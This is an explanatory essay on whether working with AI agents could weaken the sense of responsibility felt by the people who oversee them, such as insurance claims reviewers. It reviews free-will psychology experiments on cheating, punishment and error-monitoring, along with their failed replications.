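# Does exposure to AI agents weaken the responsibility people feel when they oversee AI?

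## The claim and the steps it depends on

Human oversight of AI means having a person check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human input. At an insurance company, for example, an agent might read a claim, compare it with the policy, look for signs of fraud and work out a payment. The claims reviewer who oversees the agent then reads the result, approves or rejects it, and signs the decision, which goes out under her name.

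Insurers already work this way. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, in which seven agents each handle one part of a claim and a human makes the final payout decision. According to Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz*, a trade case study, the last agent summarises what the others decided and why. The agents finish in under five minutes, then a claims professional reviews the summary and authorises the payment. Emerj quotes Maria Janssen of Allianz Services as saying it is a company principle that "the ultimate responsibility always rests with" that professional. But some claims get no human review. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of German pet insurance claims were processed fully automatically in 2025. Some US states require human involvement when insurers refuse medical care. The Kansas Legislative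 Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) lists four that passed bills in 2025 against denial by AI, including Arizona, where a health care provider must independently review a claim before the insurer denies it.

These arrangements only help if the person who signs takes the signature seriously. Some people fear that capable AI will make overseers take it less seriously by changing how they think about their own minds.

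### The feared chain

The fear has four steps.

1. Seeing a capable AI at work makes a mechanistic view of mind vivid. On this view, thought and choice are wholly the work of physical or computational processes.
2. The vivid picture lowers belief in free will, which is the belief, measured by questionnaire, that people choose their actions and could choose otherwise.
3. Lower belief in free will reduces felt responsibility, a person's own sense that an outcome is theirs to answer for.
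4. Reduced felt responsibility makes oversight worse.

Suppose the reviewer has always believed that spotting a padded invoice takes judgement. Then an agent spots one and explains it clearly, and she knows that the agent is arithmetic on a chip. She might wonder whether her own judgement is also arithmetic, done in neurons, and begin to doubt that she ever really chooses. An unfair rejection might then no longer seem like her doing, and she might read the next file less carefully.

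In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, Greene and Cohen (2004) predicted that brain science would change people's intuitions about free will and responsibility by providing vivid new illustrations of old arguments. Steps one and two are close to the same prediction, with AI agents in place of brain science. But Greene and Cohen were writing about criminal law, and they welcomed the change because they expected it to reduce the appetite for retribution. They expected people to go easier on others' guilt, whereas the fear about overseers requires people to care less about their own duties.

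Each step depends on the one before it, so the claim fails if any step fails. The reviewer may watch the agent and conclude that her own mind works quite differently. She may accept that her mind is a mechanism but still believe that she chooses. She may stop believing in free will but still feel bad about a wrongful rejection. Or she may feel nothing about the claimant but check every line because an auditor will read the file. Early experiments seemed to support the third step, but even a solid result there would not support the other three.

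### The direct route

Overseeing an agent may also weaken a reviewer's sense of responsibility directly, by reducing her control over decisions. Suppose an agent has selected the facts for a case and filled in the amount. The reviewer has a summary to check, forty more in the queue, and no time to open the underlying documents. She has less control over the result than when she worked the file herself, and she may well feel that loss. She may then feel less responsible for the result, even if she firmly believes in free will and has never compared herself to a machine.

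Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain why the loss of control is hard to avoid with agents. An agent takes many small actions. Approving each one removes the autonomy that makes the agent useful, but a person who checks only overall patterns may notice harm only after it has happened. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, adds that generative AI can shape a decision while the person is still forming it. On that account, the reviewer's influence may shrink well before she reaches the approve button.

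The chain and the direct route should have different effects. If the chain is at work, it changes how the reviewer sees herself, so the change should also appear in claims she handles without AI and in promises she makes at home. Someone who had only watched a demonstration of AI agents should show it too. If the direct route is at work, the change should appear in the decisions that AI prepared, grow as her control shrinks, and fade when she goes back to handling the whole file herself. Both could operate in the same person. So a finding that people feel less responsible when they work with AI is not evidence about belief in free will unless the researchers also measured that belief, or varied people's control while keeping their exposure to AI the same.

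### Responsibility, accountability, blame and agency

In ordinary speech, calling the reviewer "responsible" for a claim means several things at once. Researchers measure these separately, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

A person can feel responsible for an outcome without being held accountable for it or feeling that they caused it by acting. Suppose the reviewer notices a badly worded rule and lets it go. Months later, while she is on leave, the system rejects a claim under that rule. She thinks the rejection is hers to answer for, even though she took no action that felt like causing it and nobody knows she noticed the wording or will ask her about it.

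Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to someone who can reward or punish. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, treat it as a state of mind and stress that the evaluation need never take place, so long as the person thinks it might. They note that several researchers distinguish accountability from responsibility because only accountability requires an outside audience. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, break accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. The reviewer might answer to the audit team for the files that carry her name, under the claims manual, with her bonus at stake. She can be accountable in all these ways without feeling responsible or being blamed. If the system releases a batch of small payments under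 her name overnight, she expects to have to defend them at the next audit, but she does not feel that she caused them or that they are hers, and nobody blames her because nothing has gone wrong. An insurer can therefore create accountability by announcing an audit, but it cannot make reviewers feel responsible by announcing that they are.

Blame by others is their judgement that a person did wrong. For example, a rejection letter may carry a reviewer's name by default even though a colleague handled the case. The claimant may be furious with her, although the insurer has already cleared her and she feels no guilt. Blame also differs from owing an answer. Baum and colleagues argue that a person who sets an agent to work can owe an answer for what it does even if she is not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions.

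Sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its effects. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) uses pedestrian-crossing buttons to show how wrong this feeling can be. Many of the buttons do nothing because a timer runs the lights, and most people who press them don't notice. The reviewer might have the feeling even when she has nothing to answer for, as in a training exercise with no claimant and no audit. She presses "approve" on a dummy claim, the word "paid" appears at once, and she feels that she made it happen.

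Kong separates three levels of the sense of agency, which the reviewer could feel to different degrees: that she made the decision, that she moved her hand, and that she caused the payment. Researchers can ask people about these feelings directly, or they can measure temporal binding, the tendency to judge the gap between one's action and its effect as shorter than it was. They treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. But binding is an indirect measure and a poor stand-in for felt responsibility. Kong warns that causality and predictability may also produce it, and that it often doesn't match what people report about their own control.

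### Determinism, mechanism and bypassing

Whether the second and third steps are reasonable depends on some distinctions from philosophy. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives two reasons why it seems to threaten responsibility. If determinism is true, it seems that the reviewer who rejected a claim could not have approved it. The causes of her rejection also go back to before her birth, so she is not its ultimate source.

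Compatibilism is the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Some compatibilists argue that the reviewer could have approved the claim in the sense that matters, for instance because she would have approved it if she had judged the evidence differently. This simple version has well-known counterexamples, and later compatibilists have tried to improve on it. Other compatibilists say that responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise.

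Mechanism is a separate idea from determinism. A brain in which some events happened by pure chance would not be deterministic, but it would still be a wholly physical mechanism. AI is supposed to make mechanism vivid, so an overseer could take the first step of the chain without forming any view about determinism.

Bypassing is the idea that a person's beliefs, wishes and reasons play no part in causing what they do. In *questioning willusionism*, an interview by Richard Marshall, the philosopher Eddy Nahmias argues that people often mistakenly read bypassing into determinism. Suppose the reviewer rejects a claim because the invoice predates the policy. Even if the past fixed her decision and her noticing the date was nothing but activity in neurons, the date still mattered, because with a later one she would have reasoned differently and approved the claim. If her reasons had been bypassed,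 she would have rejected it whatever she had read or thought, and it would be hard to see the rejection as hers.

A mechanistic view does not by itself imply bypassing, and without bypassing it gives a person much weaker grounds for disowning a decision. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) counts anything as having free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those goals and beliefs. Humans are made of mindless cells and can still pass this test, so being made of mechanical parts does not by itself rule out free will in an AI system. A reviewer who agreed with List could watch a capable agent and conclude that mechanisms can choose, which would reverse the second step. Free-will sceptics reject List's starting point and hold that nobody has free will of this kind. How ordinary people reason about mechanisms is an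 empirical question.

However, something close to bypassing can actually happen in a workplace. If a payment goes out whichever button the reviewer presses, her reasons make no difference to the outcome, whatever theory of the mind is true. This is the most extreme case of the direct route.

### Reading an effect size

Most experiments on free will share one design. One group gets an anti-free-will manipulation (a text, set of statements or video meant to lower belief in free will), and another gets neutral material. The researchers check whether belief changed, then look for a downstream effect, which is a change in conduct or judgement that follows from the change in belief.

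Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, written *d* or *g*. *d* is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary around their group's average. *g* adds a small correction for small samples. If reviewers rate their felt responsibility from 1 to 7, with averages of 5.6 in one group and 5.0 in the other and a standard deviation of 1.2, then *d* = 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With typical bell-shaped data, a *d* of 0.5 means that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. At a *d* of 0.2, the figure is 56%.

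Measured in the same units, an effect shrinks quickly along a chain. Suppose exposure to AI made the mechanistic view half a standard deviation more vivid, and each of the three later links passed on half the change, in standard deviations. If exposure affected oversight only through this chain, the effect on oversight would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 4,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

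Published results from small experiments can overstate an effect. With thirty people in each group, a difference usually has to reach a *d* of about 0.52 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2, small studies reach significance only when chance inflates the result, and if the rest go unpublished, the published average is far too high. Researchers call this pattern, in which small studies report larger effects, small-study bias.

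## The first experiments on doubting free will, 2004 to 2014

The experiments that made the third step look plausible were mostly small, and several used passages from the same book, *The Astonishing Hypothesis* (1994) by Francis Crick, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA. In the opening, which Simon & Schuster reproduces online, Crick tells readers that their joys, memories and free will are no more than the behaviour of nerve cells and their molecules, or, as he suggests Lewis Carroll's Alice might have put it, "You're nothing but a pack of neurons." He asks whether the will might only appear to be free, but doesn't try to prove there that nobody chooses anything. He expects the question to become easier once scientists understand consciousness.

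### A prediction about punishment

Ten years later, Greene and Cohen used this picture of the mind to make a prediction about criminal justice. People usually give two reasons for punishing a criminal. One is to prevent crime, by deterring others and confining a dangerous person. The other is retribution, the idea that the criminal deserves to suffer for what he did. Greene and Cohen argue that only retribution depends on free will, so a judge who thinks nobody has free will can still lock up a burglar to prevent burglaries.

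Courts ask whether a defendant was rational, and brain science gives them no reason to stop. But Greene and Cohen think most people care instead about whether the crime came from causes the defendant couldn't control. In their thought experiment, scientists pick every gene of a man called Mr Puppet and script every important event of his childhood so that he will become a criminal. He grows up and kills someone in a drug deal. He is as rational as any other murderer, so the law holds him fully responsible, yet Greene and Cohen expect readers to pity him. They point out that genes and upbringing shaped every other murderer too. They argue that the scientists' plot doesn't explain the pity, because Mr Puppet would have had no more control over his genes and childhood if nobody had planned them.

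This is a harder case for compatibilists than bypassing, because Mr Puppet's own beliefs and desires did produce the killing. Greene and Cohen expected brain science to make old arguments of this kind vivid. They imagine a film of someone's brain choosing between soup and salad, with the neurons that favour soup in red and those that favour salad in blue. The viewer can slow it down and watch activity in the blue neurons lead to the choice of salad. They predicted that jurors who had grown up with such films would see little point in asking whether a killer could have done otherwise, though they said this was an empirical prediction that might turn out false. No scanner could make such a film, but psychologists could already test a simpler version of the prediction by lowering people's belief in free will and watching what they did.

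### Two experiments on cheating

Vohs and Schooler, in *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008), studied participants' honesty. In their first experiment, 30 undergraduates each read one of two passages from Crick's book. In one, Crick claims that rational, high-minded people, including most scientists, now recognise free will as an illusion. The other was about consciousness and did not mention free will. The students then filled in questionnaires about their belief in free will and their mood.

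Next the students did 20 sums in their heads, such as 1 + 8 + 18 − 12 + 19 − 7 + 17 − 2 + 8 − 4. The researchers told them that, because of a glitch, the computer would display each answer while they were still working unless they pressed the space bar. They also told the students that nobody would know whether they had pressed it, but that they should try to solve the problems honestly. In fact the computer recorded every press. Vohs and Schooler measured cheating as 20 minus the number of presses. Students who had read the anti-free-will passage scored 14.00 on average, against 9.67 in the control group. They also reported weaker belief in free will (13.6 against 16.8), while mood did not differ between the groups.

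Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, calculated effect sizes (*d*) of 1.20 for belief and 0.88 for cheating, both large by convention. But with 15 students in each group, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so a small or medium effect would have looked like no effect. The averages and standard deviations that Vohs and Schooler reported for cheating also give a test statistic (*t*) of about 2.4, which is still significant but weaker than the 3.04 they reported.

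Vohs and Schooler argued that the passage increased cheating by lowering belief in free will. They supported this with a mediation analysis, which checks whether a change in one measure can account for a treatment's effect on another. When they put belief scores and reading group into the same model, belief still predicted cheating and reading group no longer did. This result fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because they randomly assigned the passages and not the beliefs. If the passage irritated some students, and the irritation led them both to give answers that lowered their belief scores and to stop bothering with the space bar, the analysis could look the same even if belief in free will had no influence on cheating.

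The measure also had a problem, which Vohs and Schooler acknowledged. A student who did nothing was counted as cheating, so the passage may have made people passive rather than dishonest. Even the control group let nearly half the answers appear. Passivity still matters for oversight, because a claims reviewer who lets an agent's answer stand without working through the file also fails by doing nothing.

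The second experiment required people to cheat actively. Vohs and Schooler recruited 122 undergraduates, dropped three, and divided the rest among five conditions.

| Condition | What students read | Who marked the test | Average belief in free will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | 15 statements against free will | The students themselves | 15.56 |
| Neutral | 15 unrelated facts | The students themselves | 20.04 |
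| Free will | 15 statements for free will | The students themselves | 23.09 |
| Determinism, experimenter-scored | 15 statements against free will | The experimenter | Not reported |
| Baseline, experimenter-scored | Nothing | The experimenter | Not measured |

Students thought about each statement for a minute before a recorded voice told them to turn the page. One of the determinism statements began "Ultimately, we are biological computers", which is close to the thought that AI agents are supposed to prompt. A neutral statement gave the number of countries that grow sugar cane and sugar beet.

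All the students then worked on 15 problems from practice tests for graduate school, for a dollar per correct answer. In the first three conditions, the experimenter looked at her phone and said she had forgotten a meeting. She told the students to mark their own work, take their pay from an envelope of dollar coins and shred their answer sheets, and then she left. They had arrived in groups of two to five but worked in separate booths.

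The shredder kept the students anonymous, so Vohs and Schooler could not tell how much each one took. Instead, they divided the coins each group took by the number of students in it. Students who had read the determinism statements and paid themselves left with more money on average than those in the other four conditions, which did not differ from one another. Vohs and Schooler noted that one or two people in each group may have done all the cheating.

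The statistics for this result differ between two versions of the paper. In the journal article, Vohs and Schooler report a significant difference among the five conditions, *F*(4, 114) = 5.68, *p* < .01. Here *p* is the probability of differences at least this large if the conditions had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below .05. In a manuscript of the same paper, they report *F*(4, 67) = 2.30, *p* = .068, which misses that threshold. The comparison between the self-paid determinism condition and the other four is significant in both versions, with *t*(114) = 4.48 in the article and *t*(67) = 2.68, *p* = .01, in the manuscript.

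The two versions seem to differ because they count the students who paid themselves differently. The article's number in brackets, 114, is the 119 usable students minus the five conditions, so its analysis treated every student as a separate observation. But students who paid themselves had only a group average. The manuscript's number, 67, implies 72 observations, which fits 46 individually marked students and 26 self-paying groups. Its analysis therefore seems to count each group once, which suits the data better. Nadelhoffer and colleagues' effect size for this experiment, 0.84, matches the article's statistics, while the same formula gives about 0.65 with the manuscript's. In both versions, Vohs and Schooler also report that students with weaker belief in free will took more money, a correlation of −.47. That figure counts each student separately, so the evidence for the correlation is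 weaker than it appears.

### Helping and aggression

Roy Baumeister, E. J. Masicampo and Nathan DeWall (2009) tested other kinds of conduct in three studies, each with fewer than a hundred undergraduates. In the first, students read statements for or against free will, or neutral ones, then rated how likely they were to help in imagined situations, such as meeting a homeless person who needed money. Those who read the statements against free will were less willing to help. In the second, the researchers measured students' existing belief in free will instead of manipulating it, then gave them a chance to volunteer time for a fellow student in trouble. Students with weaker belief offered less time. In the third, students prepared food for a stranger who disliked spicy food, and the researchers weighed the hot sauce they added as a measure of aggression. Those who had read statements against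 free will added more.

The second study can't show that doubt about free will makes people less helpful, because people who believe in free will may differ in other ways. For example, they may be more likely to believe in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body. *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a 2023 study by Genschow that again found a correlation between belief in free will and willingness to help, but belief in dualism was the best predictor of helping. A mechanistic view of mind directly contradicts dualism, so people who hold that view might help less even if they still believe in free will, although this evidence is also only a correlation.

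### Judging other people

In *Free Will and Punishment* (2014), Shariff, Greene and colleagues, including Vohs, Schooler and Baumeister, tested the prediction about retribution. They first surveyed 244 Americans online. People who believed more strongly in free will supported retribution more as a reason for punishment (standardised coefficient 0.24). Belief in free will did not predict support for punishment that benefits society. This is the pattern Greene and Cohen's argument implies.

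In the second study, 46 students read either Crick's attack on free will or a neutral passage from the same book. They then imagined themselves as jurors sentencing a man who had beaten someone to death. To isolate retribution, the researchers told the students that the man would first undergo a treatment almost certain to reform him, and that further prison time would not deter anyone else. Students chose from seven options, from no prison (1) to life without parole (7), with five years at 3 and ten years at 4. The average was 2.91 after the anti-free-will passage and 3.96 after the neutral one (*d* = 0.82).

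The third study comes closer to what an overseer of AI might experience. Its 88 participants read popular science articles that did not mention free will, morality or responsibility. One group read about brain-imaging research in which people's actions did not match their sense of consciously intending them, and the other read about nuclear power and headache remedies. The brain-imaging group chose lighter sentences (3.10 against 3.83, *d* = 0.45) and blamed the killer less (5.48 against 6.03 out of 7, *d* = 0.52).

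It is less clear whether the articles worked by lowering belief in free will. In the study itself, the drop in belief was not quite significant (*p* = .07), but it became significant once the researchers controlled for mood. In a separate trial of the articles with about 200 people, the drop was significant but was only about a third of a standard deviation. A trial of the Crick passages, also with about 200 people, used a single question about free will and found a drop of similar size. Vohs and Schooler's 30 students had shown a drop of 1.20 standard deviations after reading from the same book. The gap could reflect the different questions, but small-study bias would also produce such a gap.

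In the fourth study, Shariff and colleagues surveyed students on the first and last days of a ten-week course. Neuroscience students became more lenient, moving from 3.41 to 2.91 on the same scale. Geography students moved from 3.32 to 3.08, which was not a significant change. But the two changes did not differ significantly (*p* = .64), so the study is poor evidence that the neuroscience course caused the shift. Neuroscience students who thought they had learned more about the brain did become more lenient, but their grades did not predict the change.

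New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) asked Shariff whether there was something special about neuroscience. He answered "Yes, absolutely", and contrasted it with sciences that raise questions about energy or the origin of the universe. If neuroscience unsettles people because it is about them, an AI agent may unsettle them less, because people who see that the agent is a mechanism still have to decide that they are the same kind of mechanism.

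These four studies are about how people judge others, while the cheating studies are about people's own behavior. A reviewer who came to see human conduct as mechanical might judge a claimant who had padded an invoice less harshly, yet still hold herself to the same standard as before. If she cheated more, that would not show that she had become more forgiving of others.

Blakey, Askelund and colleagues (2018), in *No Differential Effects of Neural and Psychological Explanations of Psychopathy*, later tested whether brain explanations of people's own traits affect their moral behaviour. They gave 760 people false feedback, supposedly based on their Facebook likes, about how much anxiety they feel when they do harm. Some read about this trait as a property of the brain and others as a property of the mind. The brain version had no detectable effect on moral behaviour. This doesn't support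 the idea that a brain explanation is enough to make people behave less morally, but because both groups received a scientific explanation, the study can't rule out an effect of scientific explanations in general.

### Excuse or loss of effort

Vohs and Schooler suggested two main ways in which doubting free will could lead to cheating. It might provide an excuse, because someone who wants the money can tell herself that she was never in control. Or it might reduce the effort people put into resisting temptation, because a person who doubts that she directs her own behaviour may wonder why she should try.

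A new excuse would weaken oversight when a reviewer had something to gain by cutting corners, such as leaving early on a Friday. Losing the will to make an effort might lead her to read files carelessly even when she had nothing to gain.

In one control condition of the second cheating experiment, students read the determinism statements and then had the experimenter mark their work. They earned about as much as students who had read nothing. Doubt about free will did not visibly reduce their effort on a hard test, at least with a dollar at stake on each answer. But with only about 23 students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop.

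The idea that doubting free will gives people an excuse for selfishness explains the hot sauce result less well, since the students gained nothing by serving it. Baumeister and his co-authors favoured an explanation based on self-control, in which acting considerately takes energy and people who doubt free will may fall back on selfish impulses. The participants who imagined being jurors also had nothing to gain from leniency. Shariff and colleagues concluded that doubting free will not only excuses selfishness but also weakens belief in moral responsibility itself. Of these studies, theirs came closest to the third step of the chain, but it concerned a fictional killer's responsibility rather than the participants' own.

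### The public warnings

Vohs and Schooler wrote that if deterministic messages encourage unethical acts, "insulating the public against this danger becomes imperative". They pointed to surveys in which the share of students who admitted using a cheat sheet rose from 34% in 1969 to 68% in 1989, while people's sense of control over their lives had declined over recent decades. Too much else changed in those years for the two trends to be good evidence about the effects of believing in free will. Vohs and Schooler cautioned that they had measured only minor misconduct, and that a deterministic outlook might also encourage compassion.

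Others repeated the warning. Schooler, Nadelhoffer and colleagues, in *Measuring and Manipulating Beliefs and Behaviors Associated with Free Will*, described a concern that widespread scepticism about free will could shake "the very pillars of morality". In-Mind's *Free Will in Social Psychology*, an article for general readers, cited the experiments as a reason society might support belief in free will even if the belief is false. Nadelhoffer and colleagues counted 850 academic citations of the cheating paper, and *The Atlantic*, *The Guardian* and the *New York Times* had also mentioned it. Later researchers repeatedly failed to reproduce its result.

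Vohs and Schooler measured belief, mood and cheating, but did not ask students how responsible they felt. Baumeister and his co-authors measured helping and how much hot sauce participants served to someone else. Readers could still easily take these studies to be about felt responsibility. For example, the abstract of *Many Labs 5*, a later attempt to repeat the first cheating experiment, opens with the question of whether doubt about free will reduces people's "sense of personal responsibility".

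The closest workplace evidence is a 2010 study by Stillman and others. According to Nadelhoffer and colleagues, it linked stronger belief in free will to better ratings from supervisors. *Believing versus disbelieving in free will*, a review of this research, goes further and lists worse job performance among the effects of disbelief. But a supervisor's rating reflects how well someone seems to work, and employees may work well because they expect to be checked. None of these researchers asked employees whether they felt responsible for the outcomes of their decisions.

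## Replications and the meta-analysis, 2013 to 2022

Psychologists began repeating the first cheating experiment in 2013. The studies of helping, aggression and punishment had seemed to support its result, but each had changed the materials, the measure or both. Nadelhoffer and colleagues explain that such studies are weak checks on an original result. Researchers publish the successes as further support, but they can blame failures on the changes they made and often leave them unpublished. A close replication copies the original methods as nearly as possible, so a failure is harder to blame on such changes.

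### The first failures

The psychologist Rolf Zwaan chose the experiment for a five-week university course because it looked simple. He at first expected it to work. The class needed data quickly, so it recruited 150 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants read the same passages by Crick, answered questions about free will and then did the sums. They were told the same story about a glitch that displayed the answers.

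Participants who read the attack on free will let an average of 4.53 answers appear, compared with 5.97 for those who read the neutral passage. This difference was in the opposite direction from the original study's, and chance could easily explain it (*p* = .158). Belief in free will averaged 25.90 after the attack and 25.11 after the neutral passage, so the attack had not lowered it. The correlation between belief and cheating had a magnitude of .53 in Vohs and Schooler's study and .03 in Zwaan's.

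About half of the participants said they hadn't believed the glitch story. Readers of Zwaan's blog objected that only an experimenter in the room could make such a story convincing. The participants' disbelief could explain why they cheated so little, but Zwaan found no effect among those who believed the story. Disbelief can't explain why belief in free will stayed the same, because participants answered those questions before they heard about the glitch.

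In a follow-up post, Zwaan considered other explanations. The participants had read at a normal speed, and most reported a quiet room. But Vohs had told Zwaan's team that the original students were at the University of Utah and that about half were active in the Mormon Church, details missing from the journal article. Free will matters in Mormon teaching, so Zwaan could not rule out that an attack on it might have affected these students more than most people.

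A reply under the same post describes a second attempt, this time in a laboratory with about 60 people. Those who had read the attack cheated slightly more (3.77 against 2.93, *d* = 0.23, *p* = .38). With so few people, the result is compatible with anything from a small decrease in cheating to a fairly large increase. According to the reply, *Psychological Science*, which had published the original study, rejected the manuscript, and both original authors were among the reviewers. Rejections like this one help explain why published results can look stronger than the full record.

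The next attempt was part of the Reproducibility Project, in which many teams repeated 100 published psychology studies and fewer than half of the results held up. At the time, the cheating paper was the most cited of the 100. Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla (2015) first planned to repeat its second experiment, the one with the dollar coins. They switched to the first after learning from the original authors that questions about the second experiment's analysis had come up after publication, according to their explanation quoted in Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 136)* (2018), a blog post that reviews the attempt. This fits the two sets of statistics that exist for the second experiment. When the team repeated the first experiment, they found that the attack on free will changed neither belief nor cheating.

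Monroe, Brady and Malle (2017) found that lowering people's belief in free will did not affect cheating, blame or punishment. In the subtitle of their paper, *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, they state that general beliefs about free will do not influence moral judgements, but judgements about a particular person's choices do. If the same is true of how people judge themselves, a claims reviewer's belief in free will may matter less than whether she thinks she had a real choice about the file.

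Nadelhoffer and colleagues report that in 2014 Vohs and Schooler, who wrote the original paper, acknowledged that the link between belief in free will and moral behaviour was more elusive than they had first assumed.

### Clearer materials and larger samples

Embley's team might have found nothing because of two faults in the materials. Crick's argument is hard to follow, and the questionnaire had low reliability and measured belief too inconsistently to pick up a change. *Many Labs 5* tested both explanations by randomly assigning 621 people either to a procedure based on Embley's materials or to a revised version with an easier text and a better questionnaire.

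The new questionnaire was more reliable, but the revisions made no difference to the results. When the researchers combined the two versions, the groups differed by a *d* of 0.064 in belief and 0.076 in cheating. The 95% confidence interval for cheating, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from −0.082 to 0.22. The original effect of 0.88 is far outside this range, but a small effect of 0.2 is just inside it.

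The text did not increase cheating, but because it also did not change belief, this experiment could not show what would have happened if people had come to doubt free will. However, participants who expressed weaker belief were no more likely to cheat.

FORRT's database of replications lists three failed attempts to replicate Vohs and Schooler's work. Two of these entries come from Many Labs 5, one for the whole project and one for its report on this experiment, so the list contains only two independent failures. It also leaves out Zwaan's attempts and the largest series of replications, the five studies by Nadelhoffer and colleagues.

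Nadelhoffer's team preregistered four of the five studies, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data, and ran all five online with American participants. Two studies used Crick's passages, and the other three used the statements from Vohs and Schooler's second experiment.

| Study | People | Material against free will | Difference in belief in free will (*d*) | Average score people reported, out of 15 |
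|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | Statements, 30 seconds each | 0.23 higher, not significant | Not measured |
| 2 | 283 | Crick passage | 0.01 lower, not significant | 9.52 (neutral group 10.34) |
| 3 | 268 | Crick passage | 0.17 lower, not significant | 9.78 (neutral group 10.08) |
| 4 | 804 | Statements, 60 seconds each | 0.13 lower, significant | Not measured |
| 5 | 982 | Statements | 0.15 lower, significant | 9.88 (neutral group 10.11) |

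In the three studies that measured cheating, participants took a 15-question test on paper at home. The researchers then showed them the correct answers and asked how many they had got right. Participants knew that nobody could check, and they had a reason to exaggerate because the ten people with the highest reported scores would each receive a $10 bonus. In all three studies, the group that had read material against free will reported slightly lower scores.

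After the second study, the team wondered whether the free will questionnaire was weakening the effect by coming between the passage and the test. In the third study, they put the test before the questionnaire. They also added six business ethics questions on topics such as nepotism and misleading marketing. The answers did not differ between the groups.

In the first study, the statements made people agree more with scientific determinism, the idea that causes such as genes determine a person's future (*d* = 0.54), but did not reduce their belief in free will. Vohs and Schooler's explanation requires belief in free will to fall as belief in determinism rises. Compatibilists, who think both can be true, have no reason to believe less in free will when they accept more determinism. If overseers reacted in the same way, the feared chain would stop at its second step, where belief in determinism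 is supposed to weaken belief in free will.

In the fourth and fifth studies, the statements finally lowered belief in free will, but Nadelhoffer and colleagues stress that the change on the main questionnaire was small. They had decided beforehand that an effect below 0.2 would be too small to interest them, and neither result reached that size. The drop was larger when people rated the sentence "I have free will" on a scale from 0 to 100. In the fourth study, the average was 82.91 in the neutral group and 72.93 in the group that read the statements (*d* = 0.43). In the fifth, the gap was about 7 points (*d* = 0.29). A single question may pick up a change that a longer questionnaire misses, or participants may simply have repeated what they had just read. Most people who read the statements still agreed that they had free will.

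The fifth study is the best single test of whether such statements increase cheating, because the sample was large and the statements did reduce belief in free will. The two averages imply that the statements lowered reported scores by about 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of about 0.19 to an increase of about 0.06. This rules out an effect close to the size of the original. The study is weaker evidence about the effect of belief in free will itself, because the statements lowered belief by only 0.15 standard deviations. If reported scores had risen by half as much as belief fell, the increase would have been less than 0.08 standard deviations, which is close to the upper edge of the interval.

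The study also had no group whose tests someone else marked, so it is unclear how many participants inflated their scores. If very few did, a change in cheating would have been hard to detect among ordinary differences in ability.

The team pooled the three studies that used statements and found that belief had dropped by about a tenth of a standard deviation, or a twelfth of a point on a five-point scale. They calculated that a future experiment would need more than 1,500 people per group to detect that change reliably. Vohs and Schooler had reported large changes with far smaller groups.

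Nadelhoffer's team also learned that Vohs and Schooler had told students the reading and the test belonged to two separate studies, a detail missing from the original article. Vohs and Schooler thought this had affected the results. The replications did the same, and cheating still did not increase.

### Reacting to one's own mistakes

People who check work need to become more careful after an error, and an early experiment had suggested that doubt about free will reduces that extra care. Rigoni and others (2013) measured post-error slowing, the tendency to respond more slowly just after a mistake. People who had read Crick's attack on free will slowed less, and Rigoni's team concluded that they were less motivated to control their own behaviour.

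Eben, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?*, repeated this experiment online with 400 students. Each student pressed one key for a blue circle and another for a yellow one, ignoring which side of the screen it appeared on. They did 384 trials, read one of the Crick passages and did another 384. Those who had read the attack on free will reported weaker belief in free will afterwards (4.25 against 4.58 out of 7, *g* = 0.28). But both groups changed in much the same way on the task. Across the whole sample, slowing after errors fell from 123 milliseconds in the first half to 78 in the second.

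The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about seven times more likely if the passage had no effect on slowing than if it had one. This ratio is substantial evidence of no effect, though it fell short of the ten the team had aimed for.

The drop in belief is less certain than it looks because the groups may have differed in their beliefs before the reading, when belief wasn't measured. For technical reasons, the researchers tested all the neutral readers first and the other group afterwards, instead of assigning people at random. The second group was faster and less accurate before it read anything. The researchers also excluded 39 people from that group and 16 from the neutral group for rushing the text and failing a check on it.

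Eben and colleagues suggest that doubt about free will might have reduced slowing because people who feel less responsible for an outcome may notice their errors less. This is close to the link between the third and fourth steps of the chain, but the researchers did not ask participants how responsible they felt. The task also concerned people's own keypress errors, while a reviewer who oversees an agent mostly has to catch errors she did not make.

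There is some evidence from people who make weighty decisions for a living. Eben and colleagues cite a study in which reading the Crick passage changed judges' belief in free will but not their sentencing.

### People who already doubt free will

An experiment that has people read a short text can test only the effects of a slight change in belief that lasts a few minutes, not the effects of doubting free will for years and having time to work out what follows from it. Readers still have the habits and moral opinions they arrived with, and they may not connect these with the passage. The fear about overseers mainly concerns slower change, since they may work with AI agents every day. One way to study slower change is to measure the beliefs people already hold, which vary far more than an experiment can make them vary.

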